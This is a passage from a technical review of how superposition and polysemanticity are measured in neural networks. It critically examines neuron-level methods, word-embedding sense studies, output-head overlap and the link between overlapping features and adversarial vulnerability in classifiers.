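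| Each neuron helps to compute many features | Neurons | Fourth-power loss, rare features | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |

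## Measurements on single neurons and where they mislead

Researchers don't know the feature directions of a trained language model, but they can record when a neuron fires and read its weights. They have therefore often looked for superposition one neuron at a time.

### Top-activating examples

Researchers commonly interpret a neuron by running a large dataset through the network and looking for a theme in the inputs that activate the neuron most. They label the neuron with the theme if they find only one, and call it polysemantic if they find several. It is then easy to infer that the network represents features in superposition.

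In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual coordinates in BERT, an early language model. They used the 768 coordinates of the final-layer vector that BERT computes for a whole sentence, which are residual-stream coordinates, not neurons in the strict sense. Their 624,712 sentences came from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, coordinate 221 was highest for questions about the meaning of a song. In one set of Wikipedia passages, it was highest for sentences that began with a date, and in novels, for sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

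Two annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random draws. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets of top examples for real coordinates and in 14% of the 29 random draws. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the 33 sets of top examples for random directions in the same space. The patterns were similarly strong, covering about 6.8 of the ten sentences for coordinates and 6.9 for random directions.

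The themes are real, but they come from how the sentences are arranged in BERT's vector space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the outermost cluster changes with the dataset. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

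Some meaning does carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent along a coordinate. This held for 27.0% of coordinate-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. It held in both datasets, and in the same direction, for 5.9% of pairs, compared with about 3% expected if the trends in the two datasets were independent.

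Treating a variety of themes as a sign of superposition risks a false alarm, since an arbitrary direction produces the same variety whether or not any features overlap. A researcher who infers a dedicated neuron from a single theme can also miss superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors". Over 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would have called the neuron a detector for that fragment.

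Given these results, top examples can't be used as evidence either way. The results don't contradict the feature-level claim, which doesn't imply anything about whether the ten inputs that activate a neuron most strongly will look alike.

### Neurons that two concepts share

Another shortcut is to count the neurons that respond to both of two concepts and attribute the overlap to compression. In a typical example, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, 2025) took the 30% of GPT-2's hidden-state coordinates with the highest activations for each class in a labelled dataset. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, which they interpreted as a high degree of polysemanticity.

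An overlap of 60% between the top coordinates for positive and negative reviews could arise even if none of the shared coordinates had anything to do with sentiment. Two random selections of 30% of the coordinates would share 30% of their members. A coordinate that is large on all text will also make the top 30% for every class, and positive and negative reviews have nearly everything in common except the verdict. Haider and colleagues also found that different classes tend to occupy different ranges of activation on the same coordinate. Intervening only within one class's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other classes than masking the whole coordinate.

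Ait Hou and Hwa designed an experiment to find out where such overlap comes from. They compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences, measured at the last token of a target word. The pairs fall into four groups, with average overlap $M$:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | $M_{++}$: "bank" the lender, twice | $M_{+-}$: "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside |
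| **Different word** | $M_{-+}$: two synonyms | $M_{--}$: two unrelated words |

The sentences covered 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs and came from SemCor, a corpus in which human annotators have marked the meaning of each word. If shared neurons reflected shared meaning, the average cosine similarity should be higher for synonyms ($M_{-+}$) than for the same word with different meanings ($M_{+-}$). The opposite held in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average was 0.076 for synonyms and 0.117 for the same word with different meanings.

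The word "bank" enters the network as the same input vector whether it means a lender or a riverside, and the residual stream carries that vector to every MLP layer. A neuron that detects the word will therefore fire for both meanings. Someone who labels the inputs by meaning will count two concepts on that neuron, even though it detects a single word.

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the effect as a ratio:

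$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{+-} - M_{-+}}{M_{++} - M_{--}}$$

Suppose that sharing a word adds $a$ to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds $b$, which is roughly what Ait Hou and Hwa found. Then $R_{\text{lex}} = (a-b)/(a+b)$, and the word's share of the two effects is $a/(a+b) = (1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$. Reading $R_{\text{lex}}$ itself as the word's share would therefore understate it. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to about 65%, which is still larger than the meaning's share.

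They argue that the MLP layers amplify the effect rather than just inherit it from the input vectors, but the evidence is thin. The ratio is 0.71 for GPT-2's raw input vectors and slightly higher in the first MLP layer, but most of the network reduces the effect, and the ratio is already down to 0.63 in the second MLP layer.

Ait Hou and Hwa then classified individual neurons. They call a neuron *sense-selective* for a word if its average activations for two meanings differ by more than two standard deviations, and *sense-blind* if it is active and the averages differ by less than half a standard deviation. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of neurons are sense-selective. Among the neurons that respond most reliably to a given word, selected without using its meanings, 67.3% are sense-blind and 0.1% are sense-selective.

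To test whether the two groups function differently, they ablated 142 neurons at a time, replacing the neurons' activations with their averages, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Ablating the neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating the neurons selective for the other meaning raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. Ablating sense-blind neurons changed perplexity little on either set of sentences. The 0.55 increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because ablating random neurons lowered perplexity on the same sentences by 0.64.

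Linear probes showed a similar split. They identified the meaning with 91.1% accuracy from sense-selective neurons, 68.9% from random ones and 41.9% from sense-blind ones, but identified the word about equally well from all three groups. Some of this gap arises because the neurons were selected by how well they separate the meanings. In a separate test on 20 ambiguous nouns from Wikipedia, the sense-blind group reached 83.6%, compared with 88.3% for all neurons together. Neurons that barely distinguish two meanings individually may still do so jointly, as expected if the distinction lies along a direction spread over many neurons.

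The same confound appears in sparse autoencoders. Among the latents that are active for an ambiguous word, 18 to 32% in GPT-2 and 19 to 36% in Pythia-410M fire about equally for both meanings, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same figures. A latent that fires on "bank" in every context may be a clean detector for the word, which is a failure only if every latent is supposed to stand for a meaning. But word detection doesn't explain all of these latents. One GPT-2 latent doesn't distinguish the meanings of 232 different words and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa describe it as encoding word form, but a latent that is active on almost half of all inputs doesn't identify any particular word.

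Some neurons flagged as polysemantic may be detecting a single word form. When a flagged neuron fires for two inputs that contain ambiguous words, the inputs share a word form about 57% of the time. But correcting the standard polysemanticity score to account for word detectors removes the flag from only 6.5% of flagged neurons in one GPT-2 layer, and from 10.4% on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa call this a conservative lower bound because the correction considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

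They also report that the effect is concentrated in a small subspace. Removing 20 dimensions from GPT-2's activations lowered $R_{\text{lex}}$ from 0.65 to 0.41, and removing 50 reversed the gap between $M_{+-}$ and $M_{-+}$. The reversal needs checking, because the changes they list for the two conditions have signs that would widen the gap.

Because of such false alarms, the number of neurons that two meanings of a word share isn't evidence of compression. Ait Hou and Hwa say they don't deny genuine superposition, but their diagram overstates the case for it by labelling whatever remains after the correction as genuine superposition. The remainder could equally come from perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons.

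### What a neuron's weights reveal

Weights are appealing because one can study them without choosing a dataset. The simplest measurement is the angle between two neurons' weight vectors, but the toy models show why it is unreliable. If the columns of $W$ are feature directions, its rows are the neurons' weights on those features. The angles between features come from $W^\top W$ and those between neurons from $WW^\top$, and neither set of angles determines the other.

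The pentagon stores five overlapping features in two neurons, but $WW^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, as Shi and colleagues note. The two neurons' weight vectors are therefore perpendicular, and a test based on their angle would miss the superposition. The test can also give a false positive. Two features with directions $(1, 1)$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but the neurons' weight vectors are $(1, -\tfrac12)$ and $(1, \tfrac12)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. In a real network the features are unknown, so researchers would have to use the angles between input weights in the residual stream, which adds a step to the inference.

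Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use a different statistic, kurtosis. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions gives one number per vocabulary token, which measures how strongly the neuron promotes that token. The kurtosis of these numbers is high when a few tokens have extreme values and the rest are near average. The paper proposes high kurtosis as a sign that a neuron represents a single concept.

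Other researchers had already identified some neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B as representing single concepts. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. These neurons clearly tend to have high kurtosis, but 5 to 10% of random neurons score above the median known example, and nobody has shown that those also represent single concepts.

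A small calculation shows what kurtosis can and can't detect. Suppose a neuron promotes a fraction $q$ of the vocabulary by an equal amount and leaves the rest alone. The kurtosis is then

$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)} - 3$$

Kurtosis measures how few tokens a neuron affects, which is related to the number of concepts involved but isn't the same thing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a neuron that promotes 50 related tokens has a kurtosis of about 1,998. A neuron that promotes two unrelated groups of 50 still has a very high kurtosis, about 998. A neuron that promotes half the vocabulary has a kurtosis of 1, well below that of a normal distribution, even if that half has an obvious common property. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons close to this last case, which fire at the end of a sentence, raise the probability of most capitalised tokens and lower that of most lowercase ones.

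Avrahamy and colleagues make better use of kurtosis in ROTATE, a method for splitting one neuron into parts. It rotates the neuron's weight vector to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving far from the original, then masks the tokens that contributed most and repeats the search. They call each result a *vocabulary channel*. Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights pushed the neuron's activation towards zero on inputs matched to that channel and hardly changed it on others. Removing a channel from the output weights cut the frequency of its tokens in text decoded from those weights by 87 to 90%, while removing a different channel slightly increased it.

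Splitting a neuron's weight vector into channels gives much better evidence of polysemanticity than a list of top examples, because parts of the neuron's behaviour can be switched off separately. It still can't establish superposition. The number of channels (50 per weight vector) is a chosen setting, so it isn't an estimate of how many features the neuron serves. A neuron that mixes several perpendicular features would also split into separate channels.

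### An index of polysemanticity

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to turn the inspection of top examples in image models into a statistic. For each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, they collected the 50 image patches that activate it most. They embedded the patches with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and grouped them into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores, which measure how well separated the clusters are, how closely they match the image labels, and how clearly each one fits a single text description. They calibrated each score by comparing it with its value on data that should have no structure.

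Gupta and Kumar calibrate their measurements against chance, which most neuron-level work doesn't do, but one of their three baselines doesn't work as described. For cluster separation, the chance data are the same patches after a random rotation of the embedding space. A rotation preserves every distance, so the rotated clusters are exactly as well separated as the originals, and the score should be at chance for every channel. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that it distinguishes real channels from the baseline perfectly in the last block of the network. Either the code does something other than what they describe, or the difference comes from randomness in the clustering.

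The index is also unstable. Using the top 40 patches instead of the top 50 gave a rank correlation of only about 0.42 between the two sets of scores, although all 40 patches are among the 50. Changing the text encoder gave a correlation of about 0.21 for the description score.

Gupta and Kumar then swapped patches in images for ten high-scoring channels. Replacing the most exciting patch with another from the same cluster increased the activation, while a patch from the channel's *other* cluster reduced it significantly. They take this as causal confirmation of the clusters. But if the channel really responded to both, a patch from the other cluster should have kept the activation high. The drop might be because patches only excite the channel in their original surroundings, which would make this a poor test.

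Channels in the last block scored higher than those in the block before, which Gupta and Kumar attribute partly to superposition in deeper layers. A simpler possible explanation is that later channels respond to object parts, such as dog faces and car wheels, whereas earlier ones respond to textures. Object parts are easier to match to image labels and text descriptions, which raises two of the three scores. Attributing the increase to superposition could therefore be a mistake, and problems with the index make it uncertain whether polysemanticity increased at all.

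### Selective neurons in larger models

Some neurons seem dedicated to one feature. Gurnee and colleagues found Pythia neurons that fire almost only on French text, or on code in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove that such a neuron has no other function, since a rare enough second feature would not show up in a random sample of text.

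Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, 2026) studied how the number of selective neurons changes with model size. They ran the same text through two independently trained models and looked for *Rosetta neurons*, their term for pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match by correlation. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

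Rosetta neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the other neurons did not. In language models, the measure of selectivity was the kurtosis over tokens described above. In vision models, a multimodal AI model looked at each neuron's top 20 images and judged whether they showed a single feature. Dravid and colleagues call both measures proxies, and the problems with kurtosis and top examples apply here too. In a more direct test, the team took a collection of functions in several programming languages, ranked them by the activation of one Rosetta neuron that responds to JavaScript, and kept the top ones. The selection matched the true JavaScript subset almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that also fires on JavaScript scored 0.09.

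Dravid and colleagues explain the growth law with a model of how a network divides $N$ neurons among its features. Features have importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $r$ is the feature's rank and $\beta > 1$. The network chooses how cleanly to isolate each one in a single neuron, $s_r$, to maximise $\sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1+s_r)$, with a total budget proportional to $N$. At the optimum, a little extra isolation is worth equally much for every feature that gets any, which gives

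$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

and $s_r = 0$ for the remaining features. The number of well-isolated features then grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which matches the observed exponents if $\beta$ is between about 1.4 and 2.

The model fits well, but it assumes that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the fit isn't evidence for that assumption. Suppose instead that the network has no more features than neurons, and that training aligns the most important features with single neurons and leaves the rest along perpendicular directions that differ from model to model. The unaligned neurons would then look unselective and fail to match across models, much as Dravid and colleagues observed. Most neurons could therefore look unselective without any superposition. The increasingly clean Rosetta neurons in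 larger models don't show that these models have less superposition either, since the other neurons might represent any number of rare features in superposition.

### Compound words

The strongest neuron-level evidence for superposition comes from the early layers of the Pythia models. Gurnee and colleagues used *sparse probing*, which trains a linear classifier to detect a feature from at most $k$ neurons. If the best single neuron detects the feature well, that neuron may be dedicated to it. They applied the method to more than 100 features in seven models, including 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts.

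Compound words are a natural candidate for superposition. There are far too many common word sequences for each to have its own neuron, and only one two-word sequence can end at a given token, so two of them are never active together and can't interfere that way. For each of the 21 compounds, the probes found many neurons that fired on the compound but not on either of its words in other contexts. On a wider range of text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated sequences.

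Although no single neuron can therefore identify "social security", a combination of neurons can. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all fire on the phrase but otherwise respond to largely different sequences. Another sequence may activate one of the three more strongly, but it rarely activates all of them, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

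Gurnee and colleagues found that, in four early layers of Pythia-1B, the 50 best neurons detected compound words better than the 50 best random combinations of neurons. This rules out the explanation that the neurons are just an arbitrary rotation of clean features, since random directions should then do as well as neurons. BERT's coordinates failed the same comparison. Word form isn't the explanation either, because the sequences that activate a neuron don't generally share a word.

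The neurons' resting state also suggests that some feature directions overlap. In the example of the rotated pair, the two directions are perpendicular only because one feature raises a neuron that the other lowers. The measured neurons are off for most inputs, and their activation function, GELU, never outputs much below zero, so a feature can hardly lower them. If two sequences each switch on the same neuron, their activation patterns have a positive product at that neuron and almost no negative products elsewhere to cancel it, so their directions must overlap. This overlap and the accurate readout come close to meeting both clauses of the definition of superposition for at least some word sequences.

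Gurnee and colleagues also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. They imagine $n$ features, only one of which is ever active, as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius $\alpha$. A ReLU readout with bias $b$ should return 1 for the active feature and 0 for its nearest neighbours, so

$$\alpha^2 + b = 1, \qquad \alpha^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) + b = 0$$

Packing more features into the plane requires larger weights and more negative biases. Five features require $\alpha^2 \approx 1.45$ and $b \approx -0.45$, while 100 features require $\alpha^2 \approx 507$ and $b \approx -506$. In every Pythia model, the product of each neuron's bias and the size of its input weights was markedly more negative in the early layers, as predicted.

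They rightly present this as only suggestive. Their construction has one output neuron for every feature, so it describes how to recover stored features, not how to compute many features with fewer neurons. They also acknowledge that something else could cause the pattern. The task itself could be the cause. A neuron that detects a two-word phrase has to stay off when only one of the words is present, for example by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, which already has a negative bias. A sharper response requires larger weights and an even more negative bias. A layer of neurons that each detect a single phrase could therefore show the same large weights and negative biases, so the weight statistic alone can wrongly suggest superposition.

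A probe that needs several neurons to detect a feature doesn't prove superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron each for living people, women and soccer players. The three together would detect the feature well even though each alone would detect it poorly. This explanation is less likely for "social security", because the three neurons in its probe are mostly inactive when only one of the words is present and respond to many unrelated phrases.

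Gurnee and colleagues write that demonstrating superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons, but they probed for only 21 compound words, and each layer of Pythia-1B has 8,192 neurons. They instead argue from plausibility that features outnumber neurons. They suggest that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and that recognising a name that spans several tokens requires some nonlinear computation. This is reasonable, but a model might identify many people by combining a smaller number of features for first names, surnames and occupations. The compound-word neurons are therefore evidence of overlapping, readable features in early layers, but they don't prove that features outnumber neurons.

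## Overlap measured on directions that are already known

Neurons are convenient to study because researchers don't have to estimate them, and the same is true of some directions. A table of word vectors has one vector per word, and the output layer of a classifier has one row of weights per possible answer. Researchers can directly measure the angles between these directions. The drawback is that these directions are all at a network's input or output.

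### Word senses inside word vectors

Years before the toy models, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings. These are tables that give each word a single vector, based on the words that appear near it in text. "Tie" has one vector, although it can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Suppose that a word $w$ has two senses, which occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times. Arora and colleagues argue that

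$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{s_1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{s_2}$$

where $v_{s_1}$ and $v_{s_2}$ are the vectors the senses would have if someone had labelled every occurrence and treated them as separate words.

The argument assumes a simple model of text in which each short passage has a topic vector $c$, and a word $w$ appears in it with probability proportional to $\exp(c \cdot v_w)$. Under this model, the same linear map turns the average vector of the passages around any word into that word's vector. If 70% of the passages with "tie" are about clothing, they contribute 70% of that average, and a linear map preserves the proportions.

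To test the formula, the team merged random pairs of words into invented words, so that both "senses" had known vectors, and trained new vectors for the invented words. With ten merged pairs, the predicted and trained vectors had an average cosine of 0.90 or 0.91, depending on the embedding method. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.75 to 0.77. For real ambiguous words, the team built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by its senses averaged 0.72 to 0.76. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others. The senses of a different word would have been a harder comparison, since real word vectors have a lot in common.

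These results support the linear representation hypothesis, but they don't show that features overlap, because two perpendicular sense vectors would add up just as well. (Arora and colleagues use "linear superposition" for a weighted sum, which isn't what Prieto and colleagues mean by it.)

Overlap appears in the next step, *sparse coding*. The team looked for about 2,000 directions, called atoms, such that each 300-dimensional word vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. For "tie", the words nearest to the five atoms concern clothing, league seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and, mistakenly, opera singers. If the atoms are the features, there are nearly seven features per dimension, so they can't all be perpendicular. The team set the number 2,000, but it isn't arbitrary, because the total stayed about the same when they combined the atoms from several runs and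 merged duplicates.

It is less clear how well one can recover the senses from a word's vector. In one test, the method received an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses. It found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its choices were correct, similar to the results of non-native English speakers. However, it used the full word vector as well as the atoms, because there are far more senses than atoms. Rare senses are also hard to recover. If a word has two senses whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long, a sense that accounts for 10% of the word's uses contributes only about 1.2% of the squared length of its vector.

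The study therefore gives decent evidence that features overlap in a lookup table of words. A language model starts from a similar table, but its later layers use context to separate a word's senses, and word embeddings provide no evidence about how those layers do it.

### Tokens in the output layer

A language model ends with a matrix, often called the head, that has one row per vocabulary token. The inner product of a row with the final activation vector is that token's score, or *logit*. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treat each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. There are more than fifty thousand tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so many rows must overlap.

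They wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls as a power of model size. In the toy autoencoder, they controlled superposition through weight decay. With ordinary decay, the network stores only the most frequent features, and its loss depends on how often the dropped ones occur. Reversed decay pushes every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network keeps them all. The loss then comes mostly from interference, which adds errors roughly proportional to the squared overlaps. The squared overlaps average about $1/m$ for many well-spread directions in $m$ dimensions, so doubling the width should halve the loss.

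The loss in the toy networks followed the $1/m$ prediction for several distributions of feature frequencies. When frequency falls off steeply with rank, as $r^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above about 1.5, the loss instead falls roughly as $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Token frequencies in text have an exponent near 1, so the $1/m$ prediction applies to them.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows of the head fell roughly as $1/m$, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line. They fitted the loss with

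$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

using the same $C$ and $\alpha_m$ for all models and a separate constant $L_0$ for each combination of model family and dataset. The exponent came out at $0.91 \pm 0.04$. They inferred a similar value, $0.88 \pm 0.06$, from published results on the Chinchilla models.

These exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but they don't show that overlap causes the loss. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) points out that $1/m$ is also the average squared overlap of random vectors, so a head with random rows would pass the overlap test. These models also grow in more than width, since the number of parameters rises as about $m^{2.5}$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers before the head must contribute to the loss. They suggest that this contribution may shrink at a similar rate, but they didn't study it.

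It is also unclear what should count as a feature here. If the feature is "the next token is *dog*", no readout can recover it accurately, because text is unpredictable. If it is the logit for *dog*, the head recovers it exactly, but all fifty thousand logits are linear combinations of the same $m$ numbers, so counting each one repeats the earlier problem of counting $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ as three features. Counting the rows therefore doesn't establish that the model stores more separate features than it has dimensions. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure overlaps in intermediate layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the results support a particular interpretation of the head, not a mechanism for loss scaling throughout the network.

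A model whose loss doesn't follow $1/m$ could still have superposition, so a test based on the slope of the loss curve would miss some cases. Guo and colleagues studied toy networks with equally frequent features and found that the $1/m$ law holds only above a critical width. For $d$ features of which $k$ are active on average, this width is of order $k \log(d/k)$. With 10,000 features and 50 active, that is about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width, the network drops some features entirely and its loss hardly depends on width. It still represents more features than it has dimensions, and the number of features per dimension peaks near the critical width.

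The average overlap also doesn't show which tokens overlap. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share space because they rarely occur together from features that share it because they are related, such as the days of the week. They propose measuring how much of each feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace of $WW^\top$, a measurement that could be made on the head of a language model.

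### Overlap between responses

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, propose a measure that covers the whole network. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They define

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big], \qquad F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}$$

and use the term *gradient superposition* for what $F$ measures. The entry $G_{ij}$ is large when inputs $i$ and $j$ tend to push the outputs in the same direction. In the toy autoencoder, $G = HDH$, where $H = W^\top W$ and the diagonal matrix $D$ records how often each output's ReLU is on. The overlaps between features therefore affect $F$ directly.

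The team trained small language models in 152 configurations, with twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters and different balances of depth and width. Across the best configuration at each size, $F$ correlated with test loss at 0.97. Among models of the same size, the correlation was at least 0.95 at 10 million parameters and above, but slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million.

$F$ doesn't isolate overlap, because it also depends on how strongly the network responds. A network that copies $D$ inputs to $D$ outputs has no overlap but an $F$ of $\sqrt{D}$, while a network that ignores its input has an $F$ of zero. Sun and colleagues explain the link between $F$ and loss through an ordinary linear regression, where fitting noise increases both $F$ and the prediction error. That regression has one output and no superposition, so the correlation can arise without superposition. In their toy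 autoencoder with the largest training set, a constant prediction had a slightly lower test loss than the trained network (0.9924 against 0.9932), so a low $F$ doesn't imply well-separated features either.

They describe $F$ as "a functional observable rather than a count of semantic features". Since the method identifies no features, it gives no feature count to compare with the width. It covers every layer but can't locate overlap in any of them.

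### Attacks that follow the overlap

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change designed to make a network fail. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

The capacity formula suggests why superposition makes features easier to attack. Before the ReLU, the reading of feature $i$ is the inner product of the input with row $i$ of $W^\top W$. An attacker who can change the input by a vector of length $\lambda$ shifts the reading most by pointing that vector along the row. The shift is then $\lambda$ times the row's length. For unit-length feature directions, the row's squared length is $1/C_i$, where $C_i$ is the feature's capacity, so the squared shift is $\lambda^2/C_i$. This is twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for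 one with its own dimension.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that a readout with a negative bias suppresses interference only while the total stays small. Suppose 28 features are active at strength 1 and each overlaps a target feature by 0.036, a typical value for random directions in 768 dimensions. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the interference is typically about 0.19. An attacker who picks 28 features with positive overlaps gets about 1, the same as if the target itself were active.

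*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) tests this idea on classifiers, where the rows of the output layer supply the directions. In its toy task, the input contains several numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to $m < k$ numbers, $h = W_e x$, and computes a score $\langle w_c, h\rangle$ for each class $c$. The researchers can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input, so they count only attacks that leave that answer the same.

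A change $\delta$ to the input raises the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ by $(w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. Among all changes of a given length, the most effective is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

In the trained networks, the inputs for class $c$ have directions close to $w_c$, so the best attack changes them in proportion to $\langle w_c, w_t - w_s\rangle$. If all class directions are perpendicular, this inner product is zero for every class except $s$ and $t$. If they overlap, the attack usually changes inputs for unrelated classes too. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the attack the same, so this prediction is about directions rather than individual neurons.

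The researchers compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly follows the gradient of the loss. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. Much of this agreement would be expected even without overlap, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and in a linear network the gradient of the loss points in much the same direction whether or not the classes overlap. With Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, the cosine was only 0.55 in the largest setting.

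The controls are more informative. When the width equalled the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and all 1,000 attacks failed at every strength tested. When the researchers forced one class direction to be perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. With the width fixed at 2, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

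Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Even sufficiency needs a qualification, because some overlaps are harmless. Put three class directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, and let $s_i$ be the total for class $i$. The score of class $i$ is then

$$\tfrac{3}{2}s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1+s_2+s_3)$$

The class with the largest total always gets the highest score, so no attack can succeed. When there are at least two more classes than dimensions, as in all the compressed networks above, the layer can't preserve every difference between the totals, so the network must get some inputs wrong. These lost differences make the network vulnerable, and the overlaps determine which changes exploit them.

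### Image classifiers

The same team trained vision transformers on small images, with a narrow layer inserted before the output layer. For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they predicted the effect on every other class $c$ from $\langle w_c, w_t - w_s\rangle$ and compared this prediction with an estimate from the pixel gradients. On CIFAR-10 (ten classes), the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes), it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

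This evidence is weaker than that from the toy experiments. The network computes every class score from the last activation vector, so an attack that moves this vector from one class towards another must also change the unrelated scores according to the overlaps. The correlation shows that attacks move the activation in roughly the expected direction, but it does not show that overlap made the attacks possible.

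Removing the bottleneck also gave almost no protection. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The equivalent change in the toy task had eliminated successful attacks. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this result that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of reduced capacity. The result also implies that overlap in the last layer isn't the main cause of vulnerability in these classifiers. Overlap in earlier layers, which the paper leaves to future work, could still be responsible. This is evidence against one explanation of adversarial examples, but not against the feature-level claim, which doesn't predict how robust a classifier will be.

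Overlap can also appear without a shortage of dimensions. In a transformer with 384 dimensions for ten classes, the team increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, however, weight decay reduced superposition, probably because those networks could drop rare features, whereas a classifier has to keep all ten classes and can only move them closer together.

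Some of the overlap reflects similarity between classes, such as cats and dogs. But in a fine-tuned transformer that made almost no mistakes, the class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied from run to run.

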